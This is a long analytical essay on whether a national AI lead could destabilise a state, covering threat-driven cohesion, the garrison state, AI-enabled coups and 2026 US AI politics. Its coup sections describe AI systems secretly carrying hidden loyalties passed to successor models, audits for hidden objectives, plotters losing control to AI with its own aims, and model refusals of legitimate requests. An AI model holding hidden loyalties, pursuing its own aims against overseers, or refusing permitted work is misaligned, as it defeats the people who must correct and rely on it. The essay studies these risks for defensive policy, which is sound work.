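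Stephen Walt (2016), in *The Case Against Peace*, sets out Desch's historical cases. Between 1815 and 1853 European states had little to fear from one another, and many suffered internal upheavals. The United States was also safe from foreign enemies by 1850, and Desch thought this safety helped cause its civil war. The Cold War was the "perfect" threat, serious enough to unite Americans without becoming a major war.

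These cases are weaker evidence than they look. After a run of bad harvests, revolutions broke out in France, Austria and Prussia in 1848, but not in Britain, which had been the most secure great power in Europe since 1815. The American quarrel over slavery in the west sharpened before the danger had passed. In August 1846, three months into a war with Mexico, a congressman proposed banning slavery from any land the United States might take, and the House of Representatives split largely between North and South. As in Rome, victory brought new spoils to divide, which is a different cause of disunity from the absence of an enemy.

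Americans also quarrelled bitterly during the Cold War. The Hudson Institute's *What Cold War Consensus?* lists Vietnam, Watergate, the riots over race and the draft, and the paratroopers President Eisenhower sent to Little Rock. If the Soviet collapse divided Americans, the rise of China should have begun to reunite them. The American government has formally called China a strategic competitor since 2017, but in January 2021 a mob stormed the Capitol to stop Congress confirming an election result.

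### Do threats unite people?

Arthur Stein reviewed research from several disciplines in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and concluded that outside conflict increases unity only under certain conditions. The group must already have some cohesion and effective leaders. The threat must affect all its members, and they must believe that acting together can help. Without these conditions, outside conflict may cause the group to break up.

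Rachel Myrick's *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) is the most careful test for the United States. She objects that scholars have used the Soviet case both to produce the theory and to test it. Many other things changed around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Southern states moved to the Republicans, new rules in Congress rewarded party discipline, and the news media split along party lines. Her three studies therefore look for effects within periods as well as between them.

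The first used speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 that discussed any of 30 countries that had at some time caused a security crisis for the United States. An algorithm predicted each speaker's party from the words alone. If it did no better than chance, the parties were talking about the country in the same way. During a crisis the algorithm's accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most, and the effect came mainly from a handful of crises before 1940. Some recent crises coincided with slightly more division.

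Her second study used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between how the two parties' supporters rated the president. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 2, a crisis narrowed it by 0.06 to 0.08. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, the effect had shrunk by about half and was no longer statistically significant. An election year widened the gap by about 0.12.

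The third was an experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. Most of them read a short report on the threat from China, which Myrick attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. When people were told it came from experts, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together in how threatening they thought China was. When they were told it came from the administration, the gap was twice as large as among people who had read nothing. Neither version made people significantly warmer towards the other party.

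In a later experiment, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu disagree with her about whether it matters who delivers the warning. Warnings about China raised support for a tougher policy by a similar amount among both parties' supporters, whoever delivered them, so the gap between the parties neither narrowed nor widened. But they also found no change in how Americans felt about the other party.

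The experiments are a limited guide to decades of rivalry, since reading a few paragraphs about China is very different from living under a threat for years. Myrick also mostly tests whether adding a threat unites people, which doesn't settle whether removing one divides them. A long rivalry might build habits and institutions that decay slowly after it ends. She accepts that the theory may hold better in small states or those with hostile neighbours, and cites research linking Yugoslavia's break-up to the end of the Soviet threat.

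Her results make it hard to believe that the United States stays united mainly because of a foreign threat. Party hostility is also much milder than internal instability. Americans grew more hostile to one another for three decades after 1991, but the army did not split and no state seceded.

### Would the holder feel safe?

All of this assumes that the leading state stops feeling threatened, which it might if its advantage were decisive. A state that is only well ahead would still have to worry about theft, sabotage and being overtaken.

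Strong states often feel insecure. An essay in *War on the Rocks* describes American politicians and officers who, long after the Soviet Union collapsed, considered the present uniquely dangerous and remembered the Cold War almost fondly. Campbell Craig and Fredrik Logevall argue in *America's Cold War* that a political tradition in Washington relies on foreign dangers, real or imagined. If they are right, an American government would find something to fear even with an enormous lead in AI.

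The American nuclear monopoly is again the closest precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the bomb secret by default, allowed the death penalty for some who passed it on, and cut off even Britain, which had helped to build the weapon. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, and investigators eventually screened millions of people. Both measures came before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The fear grew after the first Soviet test in 1949 and the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, which showed that there had been spies.

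This kind of fear does not necessarily unite people. Walt thinks terrorism is a poor substitute for the Soviet threat because it is hard to measure and makes citizens suspect one another. Theft and sabotage have the same drawbacks. In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. American AI laboratories employ many Chinese-born researchers, so a hunt for spies could divide their staff and drive some of the best of these researchers to the rival.

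### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described where such fear might lead. By then bombers had begun to hit cities far from any front line, so whole populations shared the danger of war. In a world of permanent danger, he thought, "specialists on violence" might replace businessmen and politicians as the ruling group. They would run industry for military purposes, make everyone work, use propaganda to keep up morale, and leave elected assemblies with little to do. He offered this as a possibility to guard against.

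The United States did not go that far in the Cold War. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output in 1953 to about 5 per cent by the late 1970s, and Congress ended the draft in 1973. Aaron Friedberg, in *Why Didn't the United States Become a Garrison State?* (1992), attributes this restraint to Americans' distrust of central power and the many interests that opposed high taxes, conscription and state planning.

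AI might weaken that protection. A government that needed conscripts and factory workers had to keep millions of people willing to serve, and their reluctance limited what it could ask. If machines did more of the fighting, production and surveillance, a government would need the consent of fewer people. A small group might use the same machines to take over the state. If a democracy became a garrison state, that would be internal instability because its constitutional order would have broken down, though the country could look calm and united from outside.

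Archie Brown's essay *The Cold War* (Rorotoko, 2026) observes that Soviet citizens who saw the West as a threat were less likely to challenge their rulers. China's Communist Party also presents itself as the country's protector against foreign humiliation. An overwhelming Chinese lead would make that claim harder to believe, but the party controls the news and could go on warning of enemies. It may also stay on guard against a coup. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) finds that rulers who seriously fear a coup often organise their armies to prevent one, even under great pressure from abroad, because the skills that win wars could also be used against them. Such rulers would be unlikely to relax once the foreign threat had gone.

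The loss of a rival is therefore only a minor danger of an AI lead. It could worsen an existing quarrel, especially where one group has accepted a bad bargain for the sake of national defence, but none of the cases shows it breaking up a healthy state by itself. It would also come late, because the leading state has good reason to feel threatened while others can still steal its technology or overtake it. Secrecy, loyalty tests and emergency powers are more likely while the lead is large but insecure, and the state may find them hard to give up afterwards.

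## Could a small group use the lead to take over the state?

Secrecy and emergency powers would also make it easier for a small group, such as a president and his staff, the managers of an AI company or a circle of generals, to take over the leading state from within. Studies of AI and war mostly leave this danger aside, and Kreps and colleagues generally use "instability" to mean conflict between states. Yet an AI lead far too small to be decisive abroad could be enough to seize power at home. To dominate its rivals, a state would have to overcome their nuclear forces. A group that seizes its own state starts inside the defences, and nobody can use nuclear weapons to stop it without destroying the country.

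### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920 a brigade of German soldiers occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor. Army commanders refused to fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water and electricity. He gave up after four days. The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the heads of the army, the secret police and the interior ministry. The coup collapsed in three days, partly because the commanders of an elite unit would not storm the parliament building.

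Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains such failures by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose an officer gains 5 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails. An officer who stays out loses nothing if the coup fails and 5 if it succeeds. The officer should join only if success looks more than two-thirds likely. If a hundred officers all put the chance at 60 per cent, they will stay in barracks and the coup will fail, but if they all put it at 70 per cent, they will join and it will succeed. Plotters therefore hurry to seize the television station and announce that they have already won.

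AI soldiers would not make this calculation. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that loyal AI agents would let a plotter bypass the coordination problem. This would matter even if the armed forces were only partly automated. If a plotter reliably controlled a third of the country's fighting power, the remaining human officers might raise their estimate from 60 to 70 per cent and join.

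AI could also remove the other obstacles Kapp met. A ministry that runs on software has fewer officials who can lose a file or delay an order. A strike achieves little if machines keep the power stations running. In the extreme case *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers, a dictator with a loyal AI workforce and army would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

### Three ways to do it

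*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it at Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

AI systems might openly obey one leader. A head of state is best placed to arrange this, because soldiers already owe him obedience and a military AI built on the same pattern would follow the chain of command. He would need the armed forces to give AI real fighting power, and the AI to obey him even when his orders were illegal. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes such an "executive coup" from a military one. The leader already holds office, so he only needs to remove the limits on his power. The main remedy is to build government AI to put the law above any person, and to require several officials to approve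 its most serious actions. Because the leader's control over the AI would be open, a legislature could see it coming and forbid it, but one controlled by his party might not want to.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the whole government but secretly serve whoever tampered with it. A company's chief executive, a few senior engineers or a foreign intelligence service might attempt this. They would need access to the system during development and would have to escape detection until the state depended on it. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about a time when AI does most of the work of building new AI, because one system with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to its successors. Outside audits, strict limits on who can alter a model and using several suppliers would make such a scheme harder.

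A small group might also have exclusive access to the strongest systems. This group would most likely be the heads of the leading AI project and any officials who work closely with them. They could use the AI to plan a takeover, break into military networks, sway public opinion or design weapons. To succeed, they would need far more capable AI than everyone else has. If automated research sped up progress enough, a company could gain such a lead over judges, journalists and police by keeping a model to itself for six months. A project could close the gap by telling the government and the public what its systems can do, and by giving other institutions access to them.

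Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about the head of an AI company or a head of state, according to *New 80k problem profile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The plotters might also lose control to the AI they used. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about the paper, pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it to do so and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacles to its pursuing them.

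### What a national lead adds

AI could weaken these checks in any country, even one far behind. A lead makes a takeover more likely only if it gives plotters something they would otherwise lack.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system giving a state a decisive advantage over its rivals would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage at home. Democracy would then depend on their goodwill. They add that racing increases this risk, because a project that has to win must work quickly, in secret and without public input. They conclude that a successful American race for superintelligence would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

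Their argument is stronger against racing than against being ahead. A state that is only weeks ahead has the best excuse for secrecy, while one that is years ahead could slow down, invite inspectors and debate the rules in public without losing its lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly argues that a bigger lead leaves less reason to race. But a government might not use its lead this way, since American secrecy grew during the nuclear monopoly.

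A large lead also leaves fewer outsiders who can check what the leading project is doing. If two countries have equally good AI, each has experts and systems that might detect and expose a plot in the other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme case, in which progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI can block all the others by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project could then choose whether to hand power back to elected leaders.

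Foreign powers have sometimes reversed coups. An American invasion force persuaded Haiti's generals to leave in 1994, and West African troops made Gambia's president accept his election defeat in 2017. Rendall and colleagues warn that a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy, leaving nobody strong enough to intervene against the state at the top. This would change less than it seems to for the United States or China, since no foreign army would invade a nuclear power today to restore its constitution. But a usurper would escape milder pressure, such as sanctions, non-recognition or support for an opposition in exile.

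### One national project or several?

Some American supporters of racing want to merge the country's AI companies into one project, like the Manhattan Project. This would put all the companies' computing power in one place, and might make it easier to guard. It would also end the race among American companies, which gives each a reason to neglect safety.

Forethought thinks a single AI project would make a coup easier. Rival companies can find faults in one another's systems and have a motive to publicise them, so a single project could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its systems. Rivals also have to sell their best models or lose customers, whereas a project without competitors could keep its best model to itself. And one project would become more closely tied to the government than five would, because there is only one president to deal with.

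A single project could have its own safeguards. The government might let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from buying media companies and lobbying politicians. But a later government could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies share their models because they would otherwise go out of business. Forethought guesses that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

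Whether one national project or several private ones would be safer depends partly on whether a president or a chief executive is the more dangerous plotter. A national project would put company managers under official supervision, which makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but it would give a president control of every advanced system at once. Several private projects would make a takeover harder for a president but easier for a chief executive. They would offer little protection if one of them got far ahead of the rest, or if all of them sold the government AI that obeyed only the president.

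### What coup research suggests

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, but mostly outside mature democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, although Turkey may since have become an exception. Chile shows that a long democratic tradition does not always prevent a coup. Its armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, six months after his coalition won 44 per cent of the vote. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

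Rich democracies have a reassuring record of preventing coups, but it may not apply to coups that use AI. *Extreme power concentration* notes that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can say no. All of these work by influencing human officers, so they protect the constitution only as long as plotters need those officers.

Autocrats rely more on dividing their forces. James Quinlivan (1999) described how Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia built separate armies and several secret services to watch one another, and put relatives and trusted groups in charge. Erica De Bruin (2018) studied 110 countries and found that such counterweights make coup attempts more likely to fail. But she found no sign that they discourage attempts. An attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, because the regular army resents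 its rival.

Dividing the forces also makes them worse at fighting. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) examined wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that armies whose rulers had done more to prevent coups performed worse in battle. In the first years of the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, limited their training and made them wait for orders from Baghdad. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave his best units more freedom and had them train in realistic exercises. In April 1988 they recaptured the Faw peninsula in less than two days.

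A state that leads in AI would face a similar choice. It could buy its military AI from three suppliers, keep the systems apart and have people approve each major step, but the result would be slower than a single system that controlled everything. The state would be giving up part of its lead to protect itself from its own machines, and a government that feared a foreign enemy would be tempted to skip these safeguards. Even an AI general that was both brilliant and obedient would not end the old dilemma, though a ruler might think it had, because the threat would then come from the people who maintain the AI. He could replace them only by trusting others with the same access.

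### One-party states

In a one-party state, the leader has most to fear from his own colleagues. Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

AI could make such a leader much safer. It could monitor every senior official's calls, movements and money, which no human secret police can do without becoming a threat to the leader. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general and a long-standing associate of Xi Jinping. A leader who distrusts even close associates has a clear reason to want AI soldiers and informers, which cannot form friendships. If China held the lead, Xi or a successor would also have the best AI systems for these roles.

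The same systems could help a faction move against the leader. When Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his widow and her allies controlled much of the press. Within a month, their rivals had arrested them with the help of the commander of the leadership's guard unit. The people who run a leader's surveillance AI would be in a similar position to that commander, but with far more information. They could hide a plot from the leader or invent one to ruin a competitor, and he would have no independent press or court to expose the deception.

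An AI lead is therefore likely to reduce the number of people who can threaten a dictator and to make each of those who remain more dangerous. A takeover might also do less visible damage than one in a democracy, because one faction would replace another and the constitution, which already gives the party a monopoly of power, would not need to change. The most dangerous time would be a succession, when two factions might each control some of the AI systems.

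### How well would the safeguards hold?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a fair test for all of these scenarios. Anyone who infers lasting harm from concentrated power must also explain why the means of correcting it would fail.

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and this may be the best protection against a takeover for now. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the American military academy with the public, predicts that commanders will keep exercising human judgment for the foreseeable future. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that international law requires a legal review of each new weapon, and that American policy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. But a single obedient commander could satisfy that policy, and the department that wrote it can change it. A race would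 also push the leading state to automate faster. The most dangerous period would come when machines did much of the fighting under rules still written for human soldiers.

Rival agencies help prevent a takeover only if their AI systems are independent. Suppose the army, the police and the intelligence service each use a system that has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three systems contain one is 0.1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if they are copies of one model.

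Courts and parliaments depend on people to carry out their decisions. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within about six hours of declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the members out. The vote could take place because they did not do so and soldiers moved slowly. Machines that obeyed such an order might have emptied the chamber before anyone voted.

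*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, gives some evidence that audits can detect a hidden aim. They trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. The aim was fairly simple, and nobody tried to obstruct the auditors, whereas a plotter would. Governments may not allow auditors even this much access. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data about how officials use a model, and that legislatures often lack both the access and the skill to check.

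The remaining safeguard is AI that refuses unlawful orders. *The Manhattan Trap* compares this to soldiers' duty to refuse such orders, and researchers began to measure it in 2026. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help in gaining power at someone else's expense. The models refused 23.6 per cent of these requests on average. They refused 13.8 per cent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 per cent when a whole society would, so they still helped with more than half of the requests that were closer to a coup. The user's existing power had no detectable effect on these refusals, although a ruler's request is more dangerous than a newcomer's. Across all requests that would shift power, the most compliant model refused 1 per cent and the most cautious 35 per cent, so a plotter who could choose between models would use a compliant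 one.

These figures are a rough guide. The requests were single messages that named no illegal method, so helping was sometimes reasonable, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A model that refuses often also does not necessarily obey the law. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' compliance with the law of armed conflict in 136 military scenarios and found that a model's refusal rate did not predict its score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, scored 31 per cent.

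An AI designed to obey the law still needs a way to determine whose law to obey. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate. After a coup, such a model might enforce the usurper's decrees and refuse to help citizens resist them. A fixed list of forbidden orders would avoid some judgments about legitimacy, but *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes this method as simple and not very robust. For example, a list that forbids attacking parliament may not cover an order to lock its doors that is presented as a security measure.

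Refusals also do not restrain the people who control the AI, because those people can retrain it until it stops refusing. Built-in refusals could stop a colonel from misusing the army's AI, but would not by themselves stop the president or chief executive whose staff maintain it. To restrain those two, a state would have to require people whom neither can dismiss to approve every change to its military AI.

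## Who controls the lead, and could the struggle over it divide the state?

In the United States, the people who build and retrain the most capable AI models work for private companies. The federal government owned its atomic bombs and paid for much of the early work on space flight and the internet, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI raise their own money. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different years and leave out military research, but the companies clearly spend far more than the government.

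A country's lead in AI depends partly on the decisions of private companies, which can delay a model, refuse a military contract or sell to a foreign customer. These companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could take the government by surprise.

The government can still press these companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That November the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned during an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. President Trump had lobbied the board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But a president has to exert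 this influence case by case, and a company can resist it in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government stop its contractors from using a supplier's products. He made the decision formal on 3 March 2026, while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

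Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions and wrote that the law did not allow "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

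On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case required a bad motive, and the appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But they held that the law in this case required only a reasonable fear that the product could be a risk, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that people would die if the model refused to cooperate in combat. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November.

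Both sides had serious reasons. A military does not want a supplier to decide during a war which orders its product will carry out. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without restricting what its other contractors used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills would now be a security risk too. The ruling also makes it harder to use AI that refuses illegal orders as a protection against coups, because such AI may sometimes refuse a legal order by mistake.

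The quarrel made America's lead less useful to its armed forces. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems, MeriTalk reported. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. A country with a capability lead can thus lose some of the military advantage because its government and its companies cannot agree on terms.

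### The companies ask for a slowdown

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower improvement of the best models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Employees made the same appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A series of AI incidents that summer had made the danger seem much closer.

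Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down unless it knows the others will too. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors pay for growth. The government also has reason to hesitate, because a slowdown in the industry could hurt the whole economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027.

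A government can solve this kind of dilemma by imposing the same limit on everyone. But Trump rejected guardrails, and on 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord instead. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, set up internal teams to check that the controls worked, and bring in outside auditors. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The point of Amodei's essay was to limit how fast companies improve their models, and none of these promises does that.

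The administration grew somewhat firmer in the autumn. On 4 October Trump gave a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, said that the public wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible if their products hacked websites. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. On 3 December the signatories of the AI accord accepted deadlines for their promises, including an outside auditor by the end of the year and a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

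By December the companies had not obtained a joint slowdown, and the White House had avoided binding limits. The main change was that outsiders would check the companies' work, if the companies kept their promises.

### Washington and the fifty states

The administration also tried to stop American states from regulating AI developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

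Technology companies want one national standard. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads an industry group, gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that states have acted because Congress has not (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

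Fiefia's bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning, though the result does not prove that voters cared about his bill.

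Congress may settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. Its first version would have barred states from imposing their own rules on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would set a national minimum instead. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

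### China's control over its companies

China's leading models also come largely from private companies, but the Communist Party can discipline them without first winning in court. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, a payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned Ma, and the Shanghai stock exchange halted the offering two days before trading was due to begin. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. The following April the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

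The regulators had a legitimate reason to act, since Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while leaving most of the risk with banks. But the campaign spread to other internet companies and frightened investors. Within two years Alibaba had lost more than two-thirds of its market value, although a slowing economy and new competitors also contributed. By February 2025 Alibaba had become one of China's main AI developers, and that month Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders to a public meeting, apparently to restore their confidence.

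Party pressure can also slow AI directly. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the Chinese developer DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon and kept criticising it, which no Chinese company could safely do to its own government. But a Chinese engineer who thinks an order is dangerous has fewer ways to say so, and the Communist Party may learn of the problem only when something goes wrong.

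### Data centres and the 2026 elections

Many Americans joined the dispute by opposing data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and often water. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports a poll of 1,000 adults in August 2026. It found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent higher bills.

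In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where data-centre construction is concentrated, with candidates who had taken a hard line on it. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures that Talking Points Memo counts as limits on data centres, although one of them, in Kansas, concerned battery storage.

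It is harder to say how many votes the issue changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The survey researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. But some people may have opposed data centres because the candidates they already liked did.

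After the midterms, investors' fear of new limits on AI cut the value of American shares by more than $2 trillion on 5 November, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Many Americans own these shares through their pensions, so when a country relies on AI for growth, its citizens have reason to fear the industry's failure as well as its success.

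Opposition to data centres is unlikely to lead to civil conflict, however, because it crosses party lines. Most Republicans voted for their party's candidates and also opposed having a data centre nearby. A country is in more danger when it splits into two hostile camps than when a broad majority dislikes an industry, and such a majority can usually get its way by voting.

### Jobs

Widespread job losses could cause a deeper division, but early studies conflict on whether AI is causing any. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

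Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) got a very different result in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had made no measurable difference to either by 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

Both findings could be right. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2 per cent of a country's workers, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is easy to miss in national figures. Companies may stop hiring beginners long before they cut the pay of existing staff. The American study compared workers within the same companies, which excludes some other explanations, but employers had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and that could also explain some of the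 fall. Both studies cover systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so they provide little evidence of how many jobs AI may replace next.

### Would a state that lives on AI need its citizens?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that the greater danger comes after AI can do most work. Rulers who no longer needed people's labour or taxes would have less reason to educate or listen to them.

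Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people and 20% from AI companies. A strike that halves the taxes from ordinary people costs it 40% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If the shares are reversed, a strike that also halves those taxes costs it only 10%, which it might accept.

The argument draws on research into states that depend on oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested three reasons: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens public demand for a say in how they rule; they can pay for larger security forces; and their economies can grow without moving people into the kinds of skilled work that help them organise.

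Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing countries can mislead, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. They followed countries over much longer periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments in many oil-producing countries took control of oil profits away from foreign companies.

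If Andersen and Ross are right, the ownership of AI companies matters a great deal. American AI profits go mainly to companies and their shareholders, so the government still depends on taxpayers and voters. It would depend on them less if it nationalised the leading companies or took large stakes in them, as it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Merging the companies into one state project would therefore make the United States more like an oil state.

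The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive this kind of income. Data centres need land, power and permits in places where people vote, whereas an oil well can be far out at sea. AI companies also need customers with money, although some could be abroad.

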